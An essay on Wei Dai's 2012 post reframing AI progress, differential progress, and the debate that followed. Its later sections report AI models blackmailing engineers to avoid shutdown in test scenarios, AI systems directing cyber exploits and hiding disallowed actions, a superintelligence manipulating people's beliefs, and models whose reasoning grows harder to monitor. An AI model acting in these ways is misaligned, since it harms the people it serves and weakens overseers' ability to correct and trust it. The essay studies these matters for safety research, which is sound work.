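# Wei Dai's "Reframing the Problem of AI Progress" and differential progress

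## The 2012 post and the idea of differential progress

Wei Dai posted the two-paragraph essay *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* on the discussion site LessWrong on 12 April 2012. Dai argued that progress in artificial intelligence is bad when it brings superintelligence (a mind well beyond any human's) nearer without helping anyone make it share human values, even if the research could never hurt anybody by itself. People who study dangerous technologies have a closely related but distinct idea, differential progress, which is to advance protective knowledge faster than dangerous knowledge.

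### Dai, LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

Dai came to the subject from cryptography. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists his announcements of versions of Crypto++, a library of encryption code, starting in 1995, and his 1998 proposal for b-money, a form of digital money that the bitcoin white paper later cited. He began posting on LessWrong in April 2009. In a post there that August, he introduced what became known as updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice.

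LessWrong was a forum about reasoning well, and much of its discussion of AI centered on one small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, now better known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Singularity University bought the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and the institute then changed its name to avoid being confused with the university (MIRI, 2013).

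In April 2012 the Singularity Institute was trying to become more of a research organization. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described its first twelve years as largely movement-building, with LessWrong as one of the programs. Luke Muehlhauser had become executive director in November 2011 and started issuing monthly reports. The first, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), mentions a winter fundraiser that had raised $40,000 and needed another $60,000. On 6 April MIRI (2012) announced that its researchers had more peer-reviewed publications on the way that year than in all earlier years together. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) also lists a camp for mathematically gifted teenagers and a reading list, "AI Risk Bibliography 2012". The institute badly wanted academics to listen at the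 time, and "AI risk" was its own label for its subject.

A Friendly AI, with a capital F, meant a superintelligence that shares human values. An unFriendly AI, or UFAI, meant one that does not, whether it is hostile to humans or merely indifferent to them. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* traces the older idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats every human at intellectual activities would design better machines. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

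People who were alarmed about AI in 2012 usually argued that an AI might improve itself very fast, that its goals might be almost anything, and that an AI with the wrong goals would probably destroy human civilisation.

### A complaint about a phrase

On 11 April 2012 Dai published *against "AI risk"*, a short post asking why the institute and LessWrong worried so much about AI and apparently so much less about other disasters. He listed five. The first three were a biotechnology or nanotechnology catastrophe, a highly destructive war, and bad philosophies spreading among humans or their successors and overriding the values people hold now. The last two involve "uploads", human minds copied into software. Uploads might multiply until each had only enough to subsist (Dai's "Malthusian" scenario), or a single ruling upload might lock in a future much worse than it could have been.

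Dai criticized the title of Muehlhauser's strategy series, "AI Risk and Opportunity", for assuming before any analysis that the risks and opportunities all had to do with AI. He also worried that LessWrong sometimes gave the impression of a doomsday cult, and wrote that concentrating on a single doomsday did not help.

Carl Shulman, who had put serious effort into researching nuclear winter, biotechnology and nanotechnology as rival dangers, disagreed. He said that most of the list was already AI risk, since brain emulations are artificial intelligence by standard definitions, and that the remaining items were smaller or less neglected dangers. Dai answered that people who hear "AI risk" picture a machine, built from scratch or modelled loosely on the brain, that rapidly destroys civilisation, and do not think of brain emulations. He cited Yudkowsky's chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic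 Risks*, which left out all three of the scenarios that Shulman wanted to count, and asked whether a newcomer would conclude that the community cared about only a narrow range of scenarios. Shulman said yes.

Nobody found a better name. Dai suggested "Singularity-related risks and opportunities", but Shulman thought "Singularity" was worse. Someone proposed "Threats and Opportunities Associated With Profound Sociotechnological Change".

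Until then, the dispute had been about breadth. At 9:18 UTC on 12 April, Dai commented that the phrase also misleads people about AI itself, and by 19:31 that day he had expanded the comment into a post, *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*. The comment became the post's first paragraph almost word for word. Dai added an opening joke, a sentence about slow losses and the whole second paragraph. He cut the comment's closing statement that the verdict covers AI progress "that is not immediately dangerous", so only the joke conveys that point in the post.

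### The text of the post

The joke comes from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who was imitating a typical AI researcher hearing about the danger for the first time. The imagined researcher finds it fascinating and says that somebody should definitely look into it and the government should pay for the work. He adds that he will continue his own research because, fortunately, it has no chance of producing a superintelligence.

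He is probably right about his own research, but wrong to think that this settles whether he should carry on. Dai's post attributes much of this mistake to the word "risk", which brings to mind physics catastrophes and astronomical disasters. A commenter under the earlier post had cited one such case. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere alight, found that it would not, and went ahead. With that kind of danger, each experiment carries its own small chance of catastrophe, and a scientist whose experiment passes the check can proceed. Dai thinks AI research is different, because papers can together bring superintelligence closer even if no single paper could destroy anything.

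Dai therefore restates the problem as "how to build or become a superintelligence that shares our values". The words "or become" extend the problem to uploads and enhanced humans, which the phrase "AI risk" had left out. The problem seems very difficult, and someone must solve it before a deadline, the date when superintelligence arrives. Dai concludes that any progress is bad if it "doesn't contribute to the solution but brings forward the date".

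The verdict applies only if both halves of that condition hold. It doesn't cover a result that leaves the deadline unchanged, however useless that result may be. As worded, it also doesn't cover a result that helps with the problem of shared values, even if that result brings superintelligence closer. The two paragraphs don't resolve this awkward case.

An exchange under *against "AI risk"* shows more clearly what kind of work Dai had in mind. One reader said he could write a program that, given enough computing power, would generate proofs far beyond human ability. The program would share none of his values but would still do nothing in the real world. Dai replied that the reader was "still falling into the same trap", because someone else could use the ideas in the design to build a system that does act on the world.

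If humanity misses the deadline, it might "be stuck with something very suboptimal even if it doesn't kill us". For this reason, Dai also objected to the word "risk", which suggests a small chance of something bad happening suddenly. He thought that "slow steady progress towards losing the future is just as worrisome".

In the second paragraph of the post, Dai names three debates, about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, whether a superintelligence can have arbitrary goals, and how sure anyone can be that a non-Friendly one would destroy civilisation. The usual case for alarm depends on all three questions, but Dai calls the debates "largely beside the point". Even if AI improves slowly, there is still a deadline, and even if a superintelligence would not destroy civilisation, people could still end up with a far worse future than they might have had. In brackets, Dai limits his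 claim to judging how serious the problem is. The debates could still matter a lot for judging how soon the deadline falls, or what to do first.

He then lists what someone who doubts the importance of the problem would have to argue. One option is that superintelligence is impossible, "not even a modest one". "Modest" refers to his post from three weeks earlier, "Modest Superintelligences". His argument needs only something well above present-day humans and does not require an intelligence explosion. Another option is that the future will turn out close to the best possible even if everyone pursues their own research and nobody looks after the big picture. The third, which Dai introduces with "perhaps", is that people do not care very much about the far future and distant strangers, and so should pursue AI for its immediate benefits.

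The last item on the list is a bigger concession than it seems, because it makes the argument depend on what people care about as well as on what AI will do. Readers immediately found gaps in the list, and Dai told one reader that he hadn't meant to imply it was complete.

### Differential progress and its narrower forms

Ten years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had started from a different worry, that bans on dangerous technologies can be broken. His *Existential Risks* (2002) argued that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that with some technologies, such as microscopic destructive robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. But governments and funders have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over which comes first. So Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*: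 "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted work that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country did it.

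Bostrom restated the principle in 2019 in much the same terms, adding that it makes sense even if every possible technology will eventually be built, because the order still matters. He also admitted that putting protective technology first is not a complete answer when the protection is much harder to develop than the thing it protects against. That may well be true of Dai's problem, since he thinks a superintelligence with the right values is very difficult to achieve.

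Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought that technology was too narrow a category. They argued that a good outcome from an intelligence explosion also depends on solving problems in decision theory and value theory (the study of what is worth wanting) before anyone builds the first superhuman AI, and neither field is a technology in the ordinary sense. They recommended *differential intellectual progress*, or "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". In AI, work on safety should outpace work on capabilities (what AI systems can do), so that the first superhuman AI is safe. Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* (2012) had linked a preprint by 31 March, twelve days before Dai's post.

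Michael Aird, writing for Convergence Analysis in 2020, found people using the umbrella term "differential progress" without saying how it differed from the other two terms. He proposed a definition that drops the word "intellectual", so that the term means putting risk-reducing developments of any kind ahead of risk-increasing ones. One example might be spreading democracy to a country where everyone already knows about it, if democracy does reduce risk, which Aird did not claim to know. Under his definition, Bostrom's idea is a special case of Muehlhauser and Salamon's, which is a special case of differential progress.

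The boundaries between these terms are not firm. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* points out that Bostrom later broadened "technology" to include institutions, ideologies and concepts, which makes his version roughly as broad as the umbrella term. People are still coining variants. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies the idea within AI, to speed up helpful capabilities relative to dangerous ones.

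### How the post differs

Dai gives a test for condemning some progress, while Bostrom, and Muehlhauser and Salamon, give a rule for ordering all of it. Suppose a researcher finds a more efficient algorithm that makes AI more capable but does nothing for shared values. If it brings superintelligence closer, Dai's test condemns it and the rule puts it after safety work, so the two give that researcher much the same advice. They differ on a theorem in value theory, which Muehlhauser and Salamon want as early as possible and Dai's test merely doesn't condemn. Bostrom's rule also puts a new vaccine near the front, while Dai's two paragraphs don't bear on it.

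The reasoning closest to Dai's is in LessWrong's wiki entry on differential intellectual progress. According to the entry, faster computers and better algorithms could help to build either a Friendly or an unFriendly AI, but a Friendly AI also requires a theory of Friendliness, which an unFriendly AI does not need. Progress on computers and algorithms alone therefore raises the risk. This is nearly Dai's argument, but it also explains why the two kinds of work should be treated differently.

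Accepting the rule does not commit anyone to Dai's verdict, however, as Bostrom's own position shows. In *Existential Risks*, he put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that humanity will have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the wait between the first dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences. Dai's post supports the opposite conclusion. If people must face superintelligence some day, the timing matters a great deal, because the solution has to be ready by then. People with either view can accept the rule, since it does not determine whether superintelligence is a technology to speed up or to slow down.

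Muehlhauser and Salamon also define their idea in terms of risk, a word Dai wanted people to drop. Some of this disagreement is only verbal. Bostrom's "existential risks" already included a civilisation that survives but never develops its technology, so he was not thinking only of sudden death either. Dai was more concerned with how AI researchers would interpret the word. A researcher who hears "risk-increasing" may well consider his own project harmless and decide that the term applies to other people's work.

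Neither the 2012 post nor its comment thread uses "differential progress" or either of the longer terms, although the preprint was already circulating on the same site. The post does not set out a programme, rank research projects or tell anyone to change jobs. Dai discussed what to do only in the comments, after a reader asked what a convinced AI researcher was supposed to do next. He said there that he hoped to slow AI progress down somewhat.

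## The argument, its premises and the objections

Dai packed most of his case into one long sentence. Taken apart, the argument of *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* runs like this:

1. The real problem is to build or become a superintelligence that shares human values.
2. This problem is very difficult.
3. It has a deadline. If superintelligence arrives before anyone has solved the problem, people will be stuck with a future much worse than they could have had.
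4. Some AI progress brings the deadline closer and does nothing towards a solution.
5. Progress of that kind is therefore bad.

The last step also assumes that no other benefit of such progress makes up for the lost time. Faster AI might cure diseases or prevent some other disaster. A reader of *against "AI risk"* asked whether the Singularity Institute felt torn between getting a Friendly AI quickly, to head off other catastrophes, and getting it safely. One answer was that unFriendly AI makes up so much of the total danger that gains in safety easily outweigh gains in speed. Anyone who rates the other dangers higher, or cares mostly about people alive today, may reach a different conclusion.

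### Two projects and a margin

Dai gave no numbers, so the ones here are made up for illustration. Suppose superintelligence is 30 years away and a solution is 40 years away. The margin (the deadline minus the date a solution is ready) is −10 years, meaning the solution comes ten years too late. Project A brings superintelligence two years closer and teaches nobody anything about shared values. Project B also brings superintelligence two years closer, but it brings the solution three years closer.

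| | Years to superintelligence | Years to a solution | Margin | Chance that the solution comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 30 | 40 | −10 | 16% |
| Project A | 28 | 40 | −12 | 12% |
| Project B | 28 | 37 | −9 | 18% |

Project A fails Dai's test, but the test as worded doesn't apply to Project B or to any other project that contributes to the solution, however little. B improves the margin, but the test still wouldn't apply if B brought the solution only one year closer and so worsened the margin to −11.

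Because the dates are uncertain, what matters is the probability that the solution comes first. If the dates were certain, neither project would change much, since humanity misses the deadline in every row. The last column assumes that the true margin follows a bell curve around the stated figure, with a standard deviation of ten years. Under that assumption, Project A substantially lowers the probability of success, even though the average case was already a failure. The probability also depends on the spread, so a gamble with an average margin of −12 years and a standard deviation of 15 years would succeed about 21% of the time, which is better than doing neither project.

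Thirty years would be a long forecast now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. The post also has a section on the many skeptics. If Patel is right, though, a project that takes two years uses up about half the time left.

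### Ways to deny the problem

Each of Dai's three ways to deny the problem's importance removes a different part of the argument. One is to claim that even a modest superintelligence is impossible, in which case there is no deadline. That claim is harder to defend than it was in 2012. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that once people automate a task, computers usually end up far better at it than humans. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest.

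If the future will be close to the best possible by default, missing the deadline does little harm. And people who care little about the far future can accept every factual premise and still want AI now. One commenter suggested asking the economist Robin Hanson whether people care about the far future or only signal that they do, and another expected the answer to be "both".

Some people who care about the far future care about it a great deal. One commenter on Dai's earlier post would choose a chance of a great long-term future, in which humanity's successors settle space, even over a many times larger chance of giving everyone alive basic medicine and an income of at least $1,000 a year. Dai's argument doesn't require so strong a preference, but it does require giving the far future some weight.

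A reader called Dai's list a false dilemma and offered two more positions. The reader suggested that superintelligence might be unable to arise quickly, or that humans might improve their own intelligence and become superintelligent well before anyone solves AI. Dai, who hadn't meant the list to be complete, asked whether a slow arrival would leave people powerless to change the default outcome, and pointed to his post on modest superintelligences. He said that anyone who expected enhanced humans to come first should think about how to improve human intelligence safely. Another participant added that even slow growth beyond present-day humans does not automatically preserve human values.

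That defends the importance of the problem, since Dai's wording already included becoming a superintelligence, but it doesn't fully defend his verdict on AI research. Suppose enhanced humans will become superintelligent in 20 years and AI will do so in 30. If Project A shortens the 30 years to 28, the deadline is still 20 years away, so Project A no longer fails Dai's test.

### "Good enough" and the orthogonality thesis

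A sympathetic commenter pointed out that the framing assumes people shouldn't settle for a good enough outcome when a better one is possible, and that the better outcomes are much better than what people would get by default. Dai agreed, and joked that this might appeal to AI researchers who are very taken with optimality. His agreement is a real concession, because someone who would be content with a safe, pleasant and rather limited future has little reason to fear the deadline until Dai can show that the default is worse than that.

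The commenter thought the high risk of an AI indifferent to humans was one of the best reasons to expect a bad default. That risk depends on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, making an AI more intelligent does not improve its goals. But one of the debates Dai had called largely irrelevant was whether a superintelligence can have arbitrary goals.

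Dai thought it was too early to conclude anything so strong. He worried that telling AI researchers AI is dangerous because values are "orthogonal" to power might lead them to dismiss the whole case. He preferred to begin with the Malthusian scenario of multiplying uploads, or to use a weaker thesis under another name. During the exchange, he said David Dalrymple had just illustrated this concern.

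The commenter then offered a weaker version, that most ways of building a general AI are unlikely to produce anything close to human values even if the builders try, and that a more powerful design makes the consequences worse. Dai recognised most of this as Yudkowsky's "complexity and fragility of values" and suggested keeping that name. The argument needs only the weaker version, because the problem is difficult as long as an AI doesn't acquire human values simply by being intelligent. The Malthusian scenario needs even less, since uploads start out with human values and competition still ruins their future.

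Readers also disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. One wished Dai good luck with putting it on his opponents. A commenter on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, a discussion between Muehlhauser and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, complained instead that people who name and defend an orthogonality thesis take on a burden that belongs to whoever thinks great optimizing power reveals something about a system's goals. Another commenter there took up that burden, arguing that evolution and game theory favour large cooperative systems and that arbitrary goals tend not to evolve. This is some evidence about minds that evolve among rivals of similar strength, but much weaker evidence about a mind that engineers design, or about whether a group of cooperating machines would include humans.

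### AI without a will of its own

Dai had told the reader who brought up the harmless proof generator that somebody else could reuse the design. The reader replied with a better version of the objection. Suppose that by 2022 everyone has powerful problem-solving software with no will of its own, and somebody with a bad idea turns a copy into a self-directed system. The reader asked why that system would beat all the people using the same software as a tool. Another commenter said that the science fiction writer Greg Egan had made much the same objection.

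Dai replied that a self-willed superintelligence could read your writings, build a model of you and work out which arguments would get you to give up your goals in favour of its own. Your tools would have to protect you from this while still letting you change your views for good reasons. If they could do that, you would have more or less solved the Friendly AI problem already. When someone proposed having the tool list equally convincing counter-arguments, Dai asked what "equally convincing" meant, and whether each pair of arguments was supposed to cancel out and leave your views unchanged.

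He also admitted that a human with superintelligent tools could manipulate people just as well. He thought this strengthened his original point, and he was right. He was arguing against the idea that AI progress is safe as long as the AI has no will to act, and good tools can bring the deadline closer even if they have no will.

A month later Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published a fuller version of the objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He used the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, but the tool displays its calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could usually separate calculating from acting and leave out the acting. He expected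 a highly intelligent tool to be so useful for thinking about Friendliness that it would make earlier theory on the subject moot.

Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. He answered that this called for security measures against reckless developers, not a theory of Friendliness. Developers did build agents. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. So the tool design offers little protection in practice, whatever its merits in theory. Karnofsky's other point is more of a problem for Dai, because if a capable tool would help solve the problem of shared values, work on that tool looks like Project B.

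### The sneeze

Another objection was that the distant effects of research are too unpredictable to count against it. The commenter compared worrying about them to avoiding bright lights because you've been convinced that your sneeze could kill people months later through the butterfly effect, without realizing that not sneezing is just as likely to kill them. The commenter also argued that AI research could have good distant effects. Powerful engineering tools might save everyone if somebody who wrongly thinks he has solved morality "unleashes some horror upon the world".

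Nobody in the thread answered the comparison directly. The answer for Project A is fairly simple. A sneeze has no known tendency to make things better or worse, whereas a more efficient learning algorithm tends to bring superintelligence closer, even if nobody can trace the steps. The comparison is a stronger objection to a confident verdict on research that both hastens superintelligence and helps with the solution, because the direction of that research's net effect may be unknown.

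### Can anyone make AI safe before it exists?

One commenter didn't see how anyone could solve a problem they knew virtually nothing about, and thought it would take "real progress towards dangerous AGI [artificial general intelligence] before one can make it safe". The commenter added that nobody could have designed provably secure online banking software before the internet existed. The only reply was a link to another post.

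The objection deserved a longer reply, because it challenges the premise that some progress hastens the deadline without helping. If safety researchers can learn what they need only from advanced systems, then people who build more advanced systems are contributing to the solution, and much of the work Dai meant to condemn passes his test.

Karnofsky had a related worry. He imagined that the Singularity Institute had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback and nobody would have tested this one by experiment. In support, he quoted Dai, who had written that a safety proof might be wrong or rest on a wrong definition of safety, and that cryptographers were still making such mistakes after decades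 of research. But Dai's complaint was partly that AI designers would not have decades to refine their proofs. Researchers may need both systems to test and years to test them, and faster progress would provide the systems sooner but might leave too little time for testing.

Suppose superintelligence arrives in year 30, and useful testing can begin only in year 25, when systems fairly close to superintelligence exist. If the work then takes 15 years, the solution is ready in year 40 and the margin is −10, as in the earlier example. If all AI progress runs two years ahead of schedule, the three dates become 28, 25 − 2 = 23 and 38, and the margin is still −10. On these assumptions, a general speed-up does not change the margin. But if superintelligence arrives in year 28 and testing still starts in year 25, researchers have three years instead of five before the deadline, and the margin falls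 to −12. So even if the commenter was completely right, Dai's verdict still applies to progress that shortens the time between the start of testing and superintelligence.

That stretch may also be less useful than it looks. *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, claims that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". If so, researchers have to experiment only on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, then rely on the results holding for a system strong enough to cause one.

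By 2026 researchers had capable models to experiment on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) followed up an earlier Anthropic study in which AI models, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, which had been enough when models were used mostly for chat but stopped being enough once they used software tools and acted by themselves.

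They first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations very similar to those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1%. They then tried examples much less like the tests, in which a human user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. These matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

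Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which states the character and values the company wants the model to have, also helped. Together with stories about well-behaved AIs, these documents cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither was written to address blackmail. Nobody could have learned these lessons in 2012, because the researchers needed a capable model to study. They also had Claude draft, review and rewrite the training examples, and misbehaviour rose to 19% when they left out the final rewriting.

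Capable models can now do some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Karnofsky's hope that AI would help with the problem has partly come true. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. They distinguished these from harder tasks, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's mistakes through.

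The evidence on how well the results generalize is much less encouraging. Training directly on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that it can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

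Lindsey also reports that newer models are becoming harder to check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So capability progress gives safety researchers better models to study but weakens one of their main ways of inspecting those models.

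Aligning current models would not by itself solve Dai's problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted for the public from an Anthropic document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but expresses great worry about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved, and that it is unclear whether their methods will keep working as models improve. They also say that the models of May 2026 were not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic.

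The 2012 commenter was right that safety researchers would learn a great deal from capable systems. But this justifies the progress that produced the first systems useful for testing better than it justifies later progress. Once testing has begun, bringing superintelligence closer mostly leaves less time for it, unless the newer models speed up safety work enough to more than make up for the lost time. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that they could do so for failures that people already know how to measure. Nobody has yet shown this for other failures.

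## What Dai proposed to do about it

A reader of *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* raised the hardest practical question when he asked what a typical AI researcher should do once he accepts the argument. The researcher is unlikely to quit his field to work on the foundations of value. He might switch to another AI topic, but it is hard to tell in advance which topics will advance capabilities. The field also rewards impressive demonstrations, so a researcher who avoids the work that leads to them will end up in a less prestigious job, with less influence over the best students of the next generation.

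Dai thought the question probably deserved a post of its own. In the meantime he listed five things that "we", the people around LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, could do:

1. Win over more AI researchers, who would vouch for the argument and support the group's own projects.
2. Talk the most promising researchers, above all the young ones, into other careers.
3. Hire the most promising researchers and have them work in secret.
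4. Take the argument to policy makers and the agencies that fund research.
5. Publicise the argument so widely that the most promising people never go into AI.

The reader replied that these ideas didn't address the problem of how to leave "a line of retreat" for someone who comes to believe that his own work does harm. More young researchers were taking the danger seriously, the reader said, but they had no obvious way to act on it apart from spreading the argument or changing careers. They needed an option that used their existing skills and didn't ruin their careers. Dai admitted that he had completely missed the point. He had thought the reader was saying that better arguments were useless because researchers would never change their behaviour. He called the real question a hard problem worth thinking about, but he didn't solve it.

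Most of the items on Dai's list aim to get talented people out of AI or keep them from entering it. Some of these people have since found the kind of career the reader wanted by doing paid safety research at AI companies, though it is less clear that this work passes Dai's test.

Other readers criticized particular items. One thought the effect of asking people to give up AI would be around zero, especially if the people asking planned to build it themselves, and joked that the institute could split cosmetically into teams of activists and developers. Secret research drew more criticism. One commenter called it the worst kind of research because nobody outside would catch the mistakes. Another doubted that a small group could achieve much, since IBM's question-answering system Watson needed more than 100 algorithms. Someone replied that Watson had started with two or three people.

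Dai said he was thinking of hiring very promising researchers who accept the argument but can't bring themselves to abandon their life's work. He hadn't meant to endorse a handful of people building a superintelligence in a basement. Hiring the researchers would at least keep their results out of the public domain, so even this suggestion was mainly a way to slow everyone else down.

That made Dai unusual. According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, people worried about extinction from AI have historically dismissed strategies for actively slowing it. One reader of Dai's post wondered who would want to slow AI, and guessed the American and Chinese governments. The reader recalled that the US National Security Agency had delayed commercial cryptography a little by classifying it as a weapon.

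### Where to draw the line

A different commenter asked whether Dai cared enough about stopping AI progress to risk something for it rather than just talk. Dai replied that he had turned down offers to co-author academic papers on updateless decision theory and had argued against anyone writing or publishing such papers, although he would like to see his name and ideas in print as much as anybody. He added that he did not realistically expect to stop AI progress and only hoped to "slow it down some".

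The modest goal fits his argument, because even a short delay improves the margin unless it also delays work on the solution by at least as much.

The same commenter asked what exactly people should slow down, and whether AI progress included statistics, machine learning, theoretical work, self-driving cars or speech recognition. The commenter also asked whether there was a *Schelling point*, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a choice that people can converge on without negotiating because it stands out from the alternatives. For example, two people who have to meet in a strange city and can't contact each other might both go to the main railway station. A limit on research is much easier to defend at such a point, because anywhere else each group can argue that the line should fall just beyond its own work.

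Dai granted that there doesn't seem to be a natural one. He added that his argument also covers fields outside AI, such as computer hardware, which makes the difficulty worse. Someone can always say that other areas are just as dangerous and ask why Dai is picking on them, and Dai was "not sure what to do about this". The commenter advised choosing an arbitrary point and defending it.

This is a bigger problem for some of the five suggestions than for others. A researcher deciding about his own career needs only an opinion about his own project, but a government or funding agency needs a general boundary and would probably have to accept an arbitrary one, as governments do with speed limits.

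### Dual-use research and the unpublished papers

Dai had already tried to draw one line, inside research on Friendly AI. In a 2011 discussion he asked whether people who wanted to do such research should avoid topics that were "dual use", meaning equally applicable to building an unFriendly AI. He gave four examples:

| Topic | What it studies | Dai's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Metaethics | What moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true | Single use |
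| Metaphilosophy | What philosophical problems are and how anyone can solve them | Single use |
| Logical uncertainty | How confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted | Dual use |
| Decision theory | What makes a choice rational | Dual use, to a lesser extent |

Any powerful AI, whatever its goals, has to act on calculations it hasn't finished, so a good theory of logical uncertainty would help everyone building one. Somebody who doesn't care what an AI values doesn't need metaethics, so progress in metaethics brings the solution closer without changing the deadline in the earlier example.

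The papers went unpublished because updateless decision theory is dual-use under this classification. Dai had also considered working on dual-use topics in secret, but he thought the results would leak fairly quickly. That view is in tension with his suggestion, some months later, that the group hire AI researchers to work in secret, although even temporary secrecy might gain some time.

Dai's restraint made it harder for the group to gain credibility. The commenter who asked about the Schelling point had also said that the group looked to a typical person like a modern doomsday cult, and that publishing recognised AI work would be a good way to earn some "street cred". Another commenter was harsher, and found it incredibly unlikely that the best person to listen to about a genuine danger would be a popular blogger with no other notable achievement. Dai answered that publishing AI work is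 a harmful way to gain credibility because it directly promotes AI progress. Some mainstream researchers already took the institute seriously, so he preferred to give them better arguments and have them lend it their reputations.

Neither side estimated how much sooner superintelligence would arrive because of a few papers on decision theory. In hindsight the effect seems tiny, since the systems that now worry people came from training large neural networks and drew little on that literature. Dai couldn't have known this in 2012. But if he gave up academic credibility to avoid a tiny acceleration, it was probably a bad trade, and we can't tell how small the acceleration is just by calling the work "dual use".

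The label is also difficult to apply. In June 2013 MIRI released a draft paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), on research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. They studied an AI that builds a successor much like itself, with the same goals, which then builds another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The AI should approve a successor only if it can trust the successor's reasoning. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb makes that trust hard to establish. Roughly speaking, a consistent system of mathematical proof can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an AI that relies on such a system can't straightforwardly vouch for a successor that relies on the same one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions for AIs that reason by strict logic, but left open the case of AIs that reason with probabilities.

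Well-informed people discussing the paper disagreed about whether it was dual use. A graduate student in machine learning thought most of MIRI's problems were prerequisites for any sort of AI, Friendly or not. Someone else, replying to another critic, said that nobody needs to solve Löb's problem to build a general AI, and that the paper was about something more specific, an AI that stays Friendly.

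### More geniuses before AI

When commenters pressed Dai about secret research, he told them that his 2011 LessWrong post, *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, still described what he thought the main effort should be. In it, he compared trying to build a Friendly superintelligence directly with first making some humans more intelligent and leaving the job to them.

Dai thought that trying to build a Friendly AI directly had a low chance of success even with unlimited money, and a high risk of producing an unFriendly AI by accident. He reasoned that there must be some minimum level of intelligence below which people have practically no chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seemed to him "at best just barely smart enough" to build an unFriendly one. Since he considered a Friendly AI harder to build, he thought it would be surprising if both required the same minimum intelligence.

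Dai's alternative was to invest in cloning or embryo selection to produce more people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. Meanwhile, he would try to delay all significant AI efforts until those children had grown up and become researchers. He also mentioned drugs, brain surgery and uploading. He thought that if the effort went wrong, the future would be more likely to reflect human values at least in part.

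Yudkowsky had already considered this strategy and tentatively decided against it. He would be pleased if enhanced humans built a Friendly AI first, but if AI turned out to be easier than enhancing people, waiting for them could be fatal. Dai replied that this comparison left out the case where an unFriendly AI is about as difficult as enhancing people and a Friendly AI is much more difficult. Trying to build a Friendly AI would then do harm, because it would take resources away from enhancement and help an unFriendly AI arrive first.

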